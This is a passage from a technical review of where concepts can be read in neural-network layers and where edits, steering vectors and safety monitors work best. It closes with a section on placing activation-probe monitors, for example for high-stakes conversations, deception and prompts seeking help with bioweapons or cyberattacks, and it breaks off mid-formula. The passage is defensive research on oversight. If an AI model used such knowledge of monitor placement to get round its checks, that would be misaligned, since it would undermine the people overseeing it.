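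The readouts also differ in how well they perform at their best layers. In 107 matched classification tests, mean pooling beat CLS 96% of the time, by an average of 8.3 percentage points. Someone who tried only CLS would usually conclude that the late layers are best and miss that a different readout does better.

### Larger models that predict the next token

Most of these results come from small models. The 25 models have 66 to 581 million parameters, and only four are decoder-only (autoregressive) transformers. Batra and colleagues tested those four only on multiple-choice questions, where the choice of layer hardly mattered. In 77% of the decoder-only curves, some layer in the first third scored within 0.01 of the best one, so the exact position of the peak means little.

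In larger decoder-only models, averaging over tokens doesn't always produce an early peak. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes probes that detect false answers to financial questions in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. When the probes read the average over the answer's tokens, their scores rose until about two-thirds of the way through the model and then levelled off. Averaging also scored higher than reading the last token of the prompt, but that token comes before the answer, so the two readouts didn't contain the same information.

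The better readout depends on the task. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) reports the opposite result for probes on Qwen3.5-9B, where the last token beat the average at every intermediate layer where the researchers tried both. A signal about an agent's next action may well collect at the final token. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compares five readouts in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Averaging the last few tokens sometimes did slightly better than the last token alone on one dataset but was less reliable on another.

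The readout can also change which layer is chosen in these newer models. In English tests of the E2B model, the method in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) selected layer 25 using the last token and layer 12 using the average.

### Choosing a layer without labels

In 383 tests on encoders like BERT, the best layer beat the last by an average of 3.00 percentage points. The last layer was itself the best in nearly a quarter of the tests, and some of the average lead must be luck. The lead also varies widely between model families. Batra and colleagues' figures imply a lead of 12.4 points for models with both an encoder and a decoder, but only 1.6 for decoder-only models.

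Batra and colleagues propose a formula, the Stable Geometry Index, that chooses a layer without labels or probes. It works as follows:

1. Run unlabelled texts through the model and collect one vector per text at each layer.
2. Measure how far the vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From these spreads, calculate how many directions the layer effectively uses, how closely the spreads follow a smooth power law, and the ratio of the largest spread to the smallest. Separately, estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring vectors.
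3. Rescale each measurement so that the layers of one model can be compared with each other.
4. Add four terms to get each layer's score, G = R + C + S + P, and pick the layer with the highest score.

R is larger when the spreads depart from a power law. C is larger when the layer uses many directions, and S when no direction is nearly flat and the intrinsic dimension is high. The last term has nothing to do with the activations:

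P ∝ d⁴(1 − d)

Here d is relative depth, from 0 to 1. The expression is largest at d = 0.8. After rescaling, a layer at 80% depth gets 1 point, one at 50% gets about 0.38, and the last layer gets 0. The four terms can add up to about 7 points, so this preference for late-middle layers is mild.

The formula gained 1.20 points over the last layer, or 40% of the possible 3.00-point gain. It picked one of the three best layers 52% of the time, compared with 39% for always using the last layer. Without the depth term the gain fell to 0.73, so more than a third of it depends on a depth preference taken from earlier experiments with labelled data. This means we can't treat the formula's choices as independent evidence that concepts peak late. Batra and colleagues didn't report how well the depth term does alone, so we don't know how much the other measurements add to a fixed rule such as reading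 at 80% depth.

The formula's built-in preference doesn't fully determine which layer it picks. In 84 of the 383 tests it picked a layer in the first fifth of the model, and these layers gave the largest average gain, 2.30 points. For decoder-only models the average gain was only 0.11 points.

### What a powerful probe can learn by itself

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

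Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an older language model with two main layers. Their probes had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. To find out how much the probes could memorize, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeping that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help here, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They then calculated

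selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Layer | Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First | Non-linear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Second | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Second | Non-linear | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

The non-linear probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it is far better at memorizing random labels. It also often mislabelled the "Systems" in a company's name as a plural, apparently because it had combined "is a name" with "ends in s".

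The first layer scores higher on accuracy and the second on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer benefit more from word identity, which is easier to read from that layer. But when simple probes had to find which word each word depends on grammatically, the first layer scored higher on both measures, though only slightly higher on selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control accuracy depends on both the probe's power to memorize and how easily it can recognize words from the activations. Control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one. If it measured only the probe's power to memorize, it would have stayed the same.

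This is a serious problem for comparing layers, so selectivity is safer for comparing two probes on the same layer. In the language models that Rizwan and colleagues studied, words were hardest to identify around mid-depth. Control accuracy would probably fall there too, which would raise selectivity in the middle layers even if grammar were no easier to read there.

Control tasks are still useful for choosing a probe. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies them to newer language models, using probes that predict words' dictionary forms and grammatical endings. Linear probes were at least as selective as non-linear ones in most models and layers.

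The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from activations at different points in a chain of reasoning. Such a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain, if later points succeed more often. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among examples at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and success. All 50 main probes beat this control.

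### When a falling score means scattered information

A probe can also be too simple. King and colleagues trained two kinds of probe to recognize actions from Veo 3's activations. The linear probe averages the activations over the whole video and takes a weighted sum. The attention probe learns which places and moments to emphasize when it combines the activations.

The attention probe did best at about 80% depth and 30% noise, and the linear probe at about 70% depth and 60% noise. From the linear probe's best point to the attention probe's, the linear score falls while the attention score rises. The information about actions has only become harder for the linear probe to use, but someone with just that probe might conclude that the network was losing it.

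King and colleagues suggest that at lower noise the relevant details are scattered across the image. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patches each carry a signal of strength 1, and the rest carry none. The average over all patches is 0.01, which random variation in the other patches could easily hide. A probe that can pick out those 10 patches reads the signal at full strength.

The attention probe is also larger, with 6 million parameters against 1 million. King and colleagues argue that size can't be the only reason for its success, because it had little advantage at 90% noise through the early and middle layers. But a larger probe can't recover information that noise has destroyed, so we would expect little advantage there even if size were the only reason. Comparing two probes of equal size, or giving both probes a control task, would be a better test.

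A low score from a linear probe doesn't always mean that a non-linear probe would find more. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compares the two kinds of probe at 19 layers of four models that process speech, looking for information about how something is said. The non-linear probes never beat the linear ones by more than 0.4 points and scored 1 point lower on average, so the linear scores were probably close to the best any ordinary probe could get from the same inputs.

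*Conditional probing* (2021) treats the form of the probe as a hypothesis about how the network encodes something, which is a sensible way to think about such differences. On this view, Veo 3's linear curve shows where actions are readable from an average, its attention curve shows where they are readable from selected patches, and neither is the single correct curve for actions.

The choice of readout can also favour some training objectives over others. According to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), image networks that learn to match altered copies of a picture tend to gather information into one summary, while those that learn to fill in hidden patches leave it spread across the patches, so linear probing underrates them. Wang and Zhang (2026) found a similar difference in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*.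 The CLS token was the main source of information in DINOv2, whereas MAE, which fills in hidden patches, benefited from a probe that learned what order to read the patches in. On ImageNet, this probe beat the best fixed order by 5.6 points. These comparisons measure how much a probe can read, and the peak layer might not move by a similar amount.

### The same object at two positions

In a transformer, a concept's location also includes a token position. To answer "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", a model presumably has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the question never names it. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, looked for such unnamed objects in models that can both answer questions and draw. They took the vector at one token and one layer, rescaled it, and put it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of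 a thing". The model then drew a picture, and three other models judged what it showed. An object counted as visible if at least two of three pictures showed it.

One of the models was Liquid, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0, and generates both text and images one token at a time. It answered 13 of the questions correctly without naming the object. The table shows in how many of them the object was visible:

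| Layer | 0 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 22 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of the description ("webs") | 2 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Best later token | 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 11 |

At the end of the description, the object was visible in 12 of 13 questions by layer 8 (29% depth). At later tokens, it was visible in 8 questions at layer 8, then the count fell and reached 10 or 11 only from layer 22 (79% depth) on. The counts for later tokens lagged even though they use the best of several tokens, which gave the object more chances to appear. Objects named in a plain sentence were visible at every layer between 8 and 22, so the drawing method was working at those layers.

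A study that took readouts only at the end of the question might therefore report that Liquid identifies the spider late, while one that took them at the word "webs" would report that it does so early. The gap is large, although the sample is only thirteen questions.

The choice of text position also affects whether a concept seems to fade in later layers. In Show-o2, the object was visible just before the answer in 11 of 15 questions at layer 24, but in none at layer 27, the last layer. At the description's last word, it was still visible in 10 of 15 at layer 27.

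Different methods of reading the same vectors can disagree too. At layer 27, on the last word of the description, the logit lens never put the object among its top ten words in the 15 Show-o2 questions, while the drawings succeeded in 10. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens found the object at a later token in 8 of 12 questions, and the drawings in only 1. As Braun and colleagues point out, a failed drawing doesn't prove that the information is missing.

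### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To compare depths across architectures, researchers would first need the same concept and the same data. A GAN can't take a photograph as input, so the networks would have to share pictures generated by the GAN, with labels from a segmentation network. A classifier and a diffusion model can process those pictures, and a language model can process captions of them. But if a caption contains the word "dog", a probe can read the concept from the first layer, so the captions would have to describe objects without naming them. The data matter even for a single concept in a single model. In *Confidently Wrong*, probes for false answers did much worse on a second set of financial questions than on the set they were trained on.

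The readout and the probe also have to match across networks. Researchers can average over positions in all four kinds of network, but only some have a last token or a CLS token. Because averaging can hide scattered details, researchers should repeat the comparison with an attention probe. Each layer should give the probe the same number of inputs, since a layer with 512 maps otherwise has an advantage over one with 64. Testing the probe with shuffled labels and on an untrained copy of each network would show how much it can achieve by itself. In diffusion models, researchers would also have to test every layer at several noise levels.

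Comparisons should match onsets with onsets and peaks with peaks, using one threshold throughout. Where a curve is nearly flat, the range of near-best layers is more informative than the single best layer. Choosing the best layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another would keep luck in the selection from inflating its score.

Finally, comparing results requires a shared definition of depth in a U-Net. In a nine-block U-Net like Stable Diffusion's, the second up-sampling block is 78% of the way along the full path. But it also receives a skip connection directly from the third encoder block, and along that route it is the fourth of six blocks, or 67% of the way. Both counts are reasonable, but they differ by 11 points, which is more than the gap between either figure and the peak at 71% in SiT.

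## Where to edit, and whether readable layers are the right ones to change

Researchers who want to change how a model handles a concept often start with the layer where a probe reads it best. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A probe predicts the concept accurately from this layer's activations, so the layer contains information about it.
2. Later layers use that information, in the form in which the probe reads it.
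3. A change made at this layer lasts until the output.
4. The layer where the probe does best is therefore the best one to change.

The first step is safe as long as the probe passes the usual controls. The second can fail because a concept may stay readable after the network has finished using it. Suppose a language model is completing "The Space Needle is in the city of", and by the middle layers the vector at "Needle" contains the answer, Seattle. Attention then copies the answer to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. A probe may still find "Seattle" in the vector at "Needle" at the last layer, but changing that vector after the copying can't affect the model's prediction. The same thing happened in the final layers of Huang and Chang's shape-counting network.

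The third step fails if later layers rebuild the concept from information the edit didn't change, for example by looking up the city again from the landmark's name. Even if the second and third steps hold, the fourth doesn't follow, because a layer with a slightly lower probe score could have much more influence on the output.

### Causal tracing

Instead of training probes, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It runs the model three times:

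1. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's name ("The Space Needle"), so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean vector at one token and one layer.

The effect of that vector is

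indirect effect = P(answer in the restored run) − P(answer in the corrupted run)

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.001 in the corrupted run and 0.401 after the restoration, the indirect effect is 0.4.

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. The noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this came from the feed-forward networks, whose effect at that token reached 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as we would expect so close to the prediction.

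In a further test, they kept the feed-forward networks at the subject's last token corrupted. Restoring a vector then still helped in higher layers, but no longer in the lowest ones. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### Changing a fact with ROME

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by changing one weight matrix. They treat the second matrix of a feed-forward network, W, as a memory that takes in a key and returns a value. The key k represents the subject and the value v represents what the model knows about it. An edit has three steps:

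1. Run several short texts that end in the subject's name and average the inputs to W at the last token. This gives the key k\*.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the feed-forward network's output. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

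The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the subject now retrieves the new value. For any key k where (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk is zero, the output stays the same, so the edit should mostly leave other subjects unchanged.

The researchers tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the false answer more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable on 75.4% of prompts after editing, compared with 78.1% before.

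"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, and carried over to paraphrases best at the 18th layer. Causal tracing had pointed to roughly the same place, which the paper treats as confirmation. However, the paper also conjectures that any middle layer could store a fact equally well, in which case the exact layer shouldn't matter much.

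### Whether tracing helps to choose the layer

Tracing and editing results agreed when averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether they also agree for individual facts. For example, if tracing places one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, does editing work better at layer 5 for the first fact and at layer 17 for the second?

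They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. For each fact, they ran ROME at nine different layers and measured success as

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) ÷ (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

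The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. The variation explained by layer probably comes mostly from the difference between the last layer and the others. Because nearly every edit succeeded, there was also little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured success on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts and another method of locating them, so the near-perfect success rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

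They then tried to make the editing task more like tracing. Besides inserting a false answer, they erased the true one, strengthened it, or restored the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy. They also tried "fact forcing", which trains the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject, almost exactly what tracing measures. They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, but even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

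Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so, which means an edit at one layer can override what others have contributed. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture, so the two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Tracing found a good general region and the right token, but not which layer is best for a particular fact. Both papers used short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters (small by current standards), so we can't learn much from either about editing other kinds of knowledge.

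Some researchers now use a default layer instead of tracing to choose one. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, runs ROME at the default layer in the EasyEdit toolkit. The results from GPT-J support using a default for simple facts, but they don't show that the same default suits moral judgements.

### Steering and the direction of a concept

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is running. Researchers add a concept's direction at a chosen layer:

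h′ = h + a‖h‖w

Here h is the vector at one token, ‖h‖ is its length, w is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction, and a is the strength. If a is 0.12, the added vector is 12% as long as h.

The usual direction is the mean difference, which is the average activations for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. A probe's direction also depends on how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose two activations are each higher by 1, on average, in positive reviews than in negative ones. Within each group they vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 100. The best linear probe divides each difference by that activation's variance, so it gives them weights of 1 and 0.01. Adding this direction to the activations would barely change the second one, although positive and negative reviews differ equally in both on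 average.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between these two extremes in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could score better just by disrupting the model more. The directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment). So even at a good layer, a probe's weights are usually not the best direction to add.

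Their probes were also little help in choosing a layer. At 44% depth, the average probe score in each model was within 0.004 of the best layer's score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They also moved directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. A transferred probe reached 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, a transferred mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its performance, although only three pairs gave a clear result under criteria set in advance. If this pattern holds up, the directions for reading a concept may match across models even when the directions for changing it differ.

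### Comparing probes and steering layer by layer

The most direct test of the fourth step is to measure probe accuracy and how well steering works at every layer of the same model. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, did this for emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. They steered one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to rate the emotion in the generated text.

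| Model | Layers | Best depth for the probe | Best depth for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 100% | 74% | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 81% | 48% | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 29% | 54% | 0.36 |

In every model, the best layer for probing was 7 to 10 layers away from the best layer for steering. The correlations were all positive, though, so layers with better probes tended to be somewhat better for steering.

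In the headline result, steering four middle-to-late layers of Qwen was about 26 times as effective as steering only layer 27, the probe's best layer. When a single layer was steered in each case, the probability of joy rose by 0.152 at layer 18 and 0.021 at layer 27, a sevenfold difference, though the confidence interval for layer 18 just included zero. Layer 27 is also a poor place to steer whatever its probe score, because it is the model's last layer and no later layer can process the change.

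Wang and colleagues call the best steering depth an "architectural invariant" because it was between 48% and 74% of the way through all three models. Three depths chosen at random would fall within a range that narrow about one time in six. The evidence from MiniCPM is especially weak. Steering four of its layers towards joy had no clear effect, so the choice of its best layer may mostly reflect noise.

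They suggest that steering works best once the model has formed the concept but before it has settled on words. In Qwen, the logit lens first placed the emotion's name among the top 50 tokens at layer 23, a few layers after the steering peak. They express the idea as

steering effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

where L_max is the last layer, θ is a minimum probe score and τ a minimum number of remaining layers. The formula predicted the best layer exactly in Qwen, but they had fitted θ and τ separately to each model, so a match means little. In MiniCPM, it was wrong by nine layers even after fitting.

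The layer where a probe first nears its best score may be a better guide to where to steer than the layer where its score peaks, at least in Qwen. There, the probe reached 95% of its best score at layer 20, close to the best steering layers for joy (18), anger (17) and sadness (20).

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech models, found that probe accuracy predicted where steering would work in some cases but not others. In HuBERT, the best layer for reading a speaker's age was next to the best layer for steering it, and probe accuracy and steering performance had a correlation of 0.64 across layers. In Whisper, the probe for a speaker's sex or gender did best at layer 9, while steering did best at layer 23, and the correlation was 0.004.

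### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the largest model with a published comparison of this kind. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied its representations of 171 emotion concepts, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They do not claim that the model feels anything.

They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token. They subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector for each one, then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

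One experiment tested whether these vectors affect the model's stated preferences. Researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, which ranged from explaining science in simple terms to data entry and fraud. They used the choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

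Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's tokens raised its rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's link to preference and its steering effect was 0.85. Readings of the activations are therefore a very good guide here to which concept to steer with.

Correlations with preference are a poor guide to which layer to steer. When Sofroniew and colleagues repeated the tests at different depths for "blissful" and "hostile", the correlation was about the same at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. They suggest that attention heads in those layers pick up the emotion from the activity's tokens when the model compares the options. If so, the emotion can still be read from those tokens in later layers, after the model has used it. The second step fails here in the same way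 as in the Space Needle example.

A strong effect can also come from disrupting the model. When the researchers asked it to describe explaining science in simple terms, moderate steering with "hostile" produced a bitter description of the task, but stronger steering produced a string of insults that barely mentioned science. An edit that scores well on tone may have left the model unable to answer the question.

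### When later layers undo a change

*Stories in Space* (2026) describes a failure of the third step. The researchers chose layer 9 because probes for all their concepts did nearly as well as possible there, but steering at that layer alone did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers of where the researchers had added the direction. Steering a range of layers made the effect last to the output. The researchers attribute the disappearance to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance.

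Steering several layers also worked better in Qwen2.5-Omni, where steering four layers raised the probability of joy by 0.549, 3.6 times the effect of steering layer 18 alone. But the researchers added a full-strength vector at each layer, so the total steering was about four times as large. To show that spreading the change out is better in itself, they would have to divide the same total among the layers.

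How much the choice of layer matters also varies between models, as Henry's ablations showed.

### Predicting where steering will work

The logit lens might be a better guide to the best layer than probe accuracy. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes scoring each layer by how often the lens ranks the correct next token first for prompts like "Paris is the capital of".

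In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect at all. The logit-lens score was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering became effective in the late layers too:

| Task | Layer with the best logit-lens score | Layer where steering worked best | Share of the best effect obtained |
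|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Opposites, plurals and tenses | 24 | 23 | 99.7% |
| Geography | 25 | 22 | 0.1% |

The logit lens picked the best layer or one next to it for four of the five tasks, but for geography it picked a layer where steering hardly worked. Some of the successes rest on very little data. The steering direction for analogies came from only three prompts with the target answer, and the direction for opposites, plurals and tenses came from four.

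Steering at the middle layer, a popular default, worked poorly. Steering at layer 22 turned "Big Ben is located in" into a sentence about "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 had no effect.

The logit lens works here partly because it measures almost the same thing as the outcome. The lens uses the model's own vocabulary scoring, so if a direction scores highly for "Paris", adding it in a late layer will make "Paris" more likely. Billa tested only tasks with a single-token answer, and the best layers were at around 90% depth. In Wang and colleagues' models, steering the emotional tone of whole passages worked best at 48 to 74% depth, before the layers where the emotion's name became a likely next word. The best layer for an edit probably depends on whether the goal is to produce one particular word or to change everything the model writes.

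### Removing a concept from an image generator

In image generators, too, the depth where an edit works varies between models, as Schaerf's layer swaps showed for diffusion models.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, studied Infinity-8B, a newer kind of generator that draws a picture in 10 steps, from a coarse grid to a fine one. At each step, or scale, it predicts the whole grid at once, using the prompt and the coarser grids. A concept's location therefore consists of a layer, a scale and a position in the grid.

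Their method, LoCo, ranks these locations by how much the concept's words in the prompt feed into each one. For a single attention head, the score at layer l, scale s and position p is

score(l, s, p) = ‖Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ‖

where j runs over the concept's words, αⱼ is the attention that the position pays to word j, and vⱼ is the vector it receives from that word. LoCo combines all the heads and averages over many prompts. This measures attention to the prompt, not decodability. A position could get the concept from a coarser grid instead of the prompt, so a probe might read it easily where the LoCo score is low.

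To remove a concept without training, Jiang and colleagues swap in a neutral prompt at the top 5% of locations. For "The Batman walking in a snowy forest", those locations receive "a person walking in a snowy forest". They also fine-tuned the model, limiting the changes to the same locations. The main test used prompts that tend to produce nudity, and measured FID (lower is better) on pictures from 10,000 ordinary captions:

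| Change to Infinity-8B | Detected nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211 | 29.32 |
| Neutral prompt at the top 5% of locations, no training | 55 | 52.42 |
| Fine-tuning the top 5% | 75 | 29.90 |
| Fine-tuning the top 1% | 118 | 29.42 |
| Fine-tuning the top 10% | 59 | 32.14 |
| Fine-tuning chosen layers only | 96 | 33.21 |
| Fine-tuning chosen scales only | 159 | 48.24 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 82 | 30.14 |

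Swapping the prompt removed about three-quarters of the detected nudity but seriously damaged ordinary pictures. Fine-tuning the top 5% removed somewhat less and left the quality of ordinary pictures almost unchanged. Its advantage over fine-tuning the whole model is small, and Jiang and colleagues report no margin of error, so the clearest benefit is that training took 6 minutes instead of 35.

Choosing only which layers to change left more nudity and damaged ordinary pictures more than fine-tuning the whole model did. In this generator, layers are too coarse a unit for choosing where to edit.

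A control experiment supports the ranking. The researchers edited the top 5% of locations, the bottom 5% or a random 5%, and used CLIP to measure how well the pictures still matched the concept. The score fell from 0.284 to 0.185 for the top locations, 0.252 for the random ones and 0.282 for the bottom ones. The random locations are a better comparison than the bottom ones, which receive so little from the concept's words that replacing those words could hardly matter. Editing the random locations also damaged the background, which editing the top ones did not.

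Locating a concept helped with editing here but not in GPT-J. A likely reason is that LoCo's score measures the pathway that the edit changes. It ranks locations by how much they receive from the concept's words, and the edit replaces those words. In GPT-J, causal tracing measured the effect of activations, but ROME changed weights. The other results fit this explanation, since tracing was most informative for fact forcing, the editing task most like tracing, and the logit lens predicted steering when the goal was a particular next word.

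### What to check before choosing an edit layer

The safest way to choose a layer is to try the intended edit at many layers and measure the output. This can take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues generated 16,800 texts to test three emotions in one model. A measurement that takes less computation can narrow the search if it tests the same pathway as the edit. Billa estimates that the logit lens takes about a thirtieth as much computation as trying every layer of a 32-layer model, but it is only a sensible shortcut when the edit is meant to produce a specific word. A probe's onset is a reasonable place to start and is more useful than its peak, especially if the curve is flat or highest at the last layer.

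Several checks can prevent a misleading result:

- **Measure the effect at the output.** A lower probe score at the edited layer isn't enough.
- **Add a random direction of the same size.** In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards joy at the last layer did no better than this.
- **Compare layers at equal side effects.** Otherwise the winning layer may just be the one where the edit disturbs the model most.
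- **Test paraphrases and similar cases.** An edit about Pierre Curie should survive rewording and should not turn other physicists into doctors.
- **Try a group of neighbouring layers.** If this works where a single layer fails, with the total size of the change held constant, later layers may be undoing the single edit.
- **Choose the layer on one set of examples and test it on another.** This matters as much for edits as for probes.

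Finally, editing the chosen layer should work better than editing a fixed default layer. For facts in GPT-J, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using causal tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

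## Where to place monitors

A monitor only has to detect a concept, so it can use a layer where editing the concept would have no effect. But its probe has to be accurate on new kinds of input as well as on the training data, and has to raise the alarm early enough for someone to act.

The best layer for a monitor may depend on the kind of text it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the best layer for detecting false answers in synthetic data was far from the best ones for natural text, so a developer with only synthetic data could easily have chosen a poor layer for real users.

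A monitor can read an early layer, an early token or an early denoising step. A language model runs all its layers for every token, so a monitor that reads layer 20 of 80 instead of layer 60 raises the alarm only half of one token's processing time sooner. A monitor that reads the prompt instead of the finished answer can raise it thousands of tokens sooner. In a diffusion model, stopping after 5 of 25 denoising steps avoids 80% of the denoising computation.

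### How published monitors chose their layers

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The monitor uses activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B (39% depth). They chose the layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the training data and testing on the rest. In a later run, accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then fell slowly, so a monitor placed a few layers away would have lost little accuracy on this data.

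GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. McKenzie and colleagues then tested the probe on six other datasets, including medical notes and real conversations with chatbots, and the average AUC was above 0.91. These tests show that layer 31 works on new data, but not that it works better there than other layers. They cite a similar success by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who used linear probes to detect deception across varied datasets. That result is also evidence of how well a probe generalizes, and by itself it doesn't show whether the layer was a good choice.

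In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash to help with cyberattacks. The probes read the layer halfway through the model. The researchers focused on probe design and did not compare these probes with ones that read every layer, which they list as a limitation.

In the earlier of two relevant Anthropic studies, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested ways to detect prompts about biological weapons, using models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. In early experiments, linear probes worked consistently well up to the final layer. The researchers also built classifiers that branch off from the main model near its end and have their own retrained copies of the last layers. Performance did not clearly differ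 between classifiers with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 retrained layers, even though the test prompts included unfamiliar disguises and attacks by outside testers. The depth of the branch therefore seems to matter little, but a classifier that branches off earlier also has more layers to train, which could compensate for less useful activations at that depth.

The later study provides the only direct test of combining layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. At token t, its score is

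z_t = W · [h_t¹; h_t²; …; h_t^L] + b

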